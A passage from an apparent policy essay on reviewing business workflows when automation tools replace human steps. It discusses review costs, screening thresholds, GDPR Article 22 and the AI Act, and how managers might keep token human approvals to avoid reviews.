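In her review, the owner should list the people who still act on cases, with the evidence that they affect the outcomes, and check whether earlier risk assessments rely on a person the new tool would replace. If the workflow makes decisions about individuals, she should ask how Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act apply to all the tools together. She can then approve the change, approve it with a safeguard such as a random sample, or reject it. She should also record how the company would restore the human step and who would still know how to do it.

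### What the reviews would cost

If each review takes 20 hours and delays the purchase by a month, the three reviews at the invoice company take 60 hours and postpone 1,800 hours of savings. All five tools together save nearly 3,000 hours a month, so this one-time loss of 1,860 hours equals about 19 days of the full savings. The company would lose less if it began each review while still negotiating the contract.

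Delaying a tool that prevents mistakes wastes staff time and lets the mistakes continue. A securities firm that has to wait a month to stop retyping trades will have another month of typing errors, and the review may find no safeguard worth keeping. Applying the full procedure to every workflow would therefore delay a lot of harmless automation.

Environmental law deals with this by screening projects to decide which need a full assessment, and a company can do the same. Suppose 60 workflows cross a threshold in a year and a full review takes 20 hours. Reviewing them all would take 1,200 hours. If an hour of screening for each shows that only ten could seriously harm someone or cause losses that are hard to reverse, the total falls to 260 hours. The screening should consider what a mistake anywhere in the workflow could do, because considering only the new tool would repeat the fault of the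 separate risk assessments.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Half of the original time is arbitrary, and a workflow may lose its only useful check long before reaching it. A company could start with high-stakes workflows and adjust the thresholds after a year, based on whether the reviews had changed any decisions.

### The incentive to keep token approvals

A rule that counts human steps gives managers a reason to keep human steps that do nothing. The invoice company could avoid its third review by buying a tool that recommends approvals and having the manager release the invoices in bulk. Staff would still officially handle every invoice at one step, but the company would be paying for a check that stopped no errors. Article 22 creates the same incentive because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

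A threshold for human minutes makes this harder only if it is low enough. The manager's bulk approvals would cut the human time from 2 minutes to almost zero, but the company would have passed the 9-minute threshold well before then. A second threshold at 10% of the starting figure, or 1.8 minutes, would catch them. The company could also count a step as human only if the reviewer has recently caught a set share of errors planted as a test. A reviewer who failed the test would then trigger a review, even if nobody had bought anything.

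Departments might also change where a workflow starts and ends. If one department's workflow ends at approval and another's begins at payment, each can show that a person is involved in its part, even though no one follows an invoice all the way through. The rule should therefore define a workflow's start and end by events outside the company's control, in this case the invoice arriving and the supplier receiving the money.

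Managers will have less reason to create token approvals if a review can end with permission to remove people from a workflow. If tests show that the manager's approvals make no difference and cannot be improved, the owner should be able to end them and record why. If every review had to end with another signature, departments would learn to avoid reviews, and workflows would fill with people who have no influence on the result.
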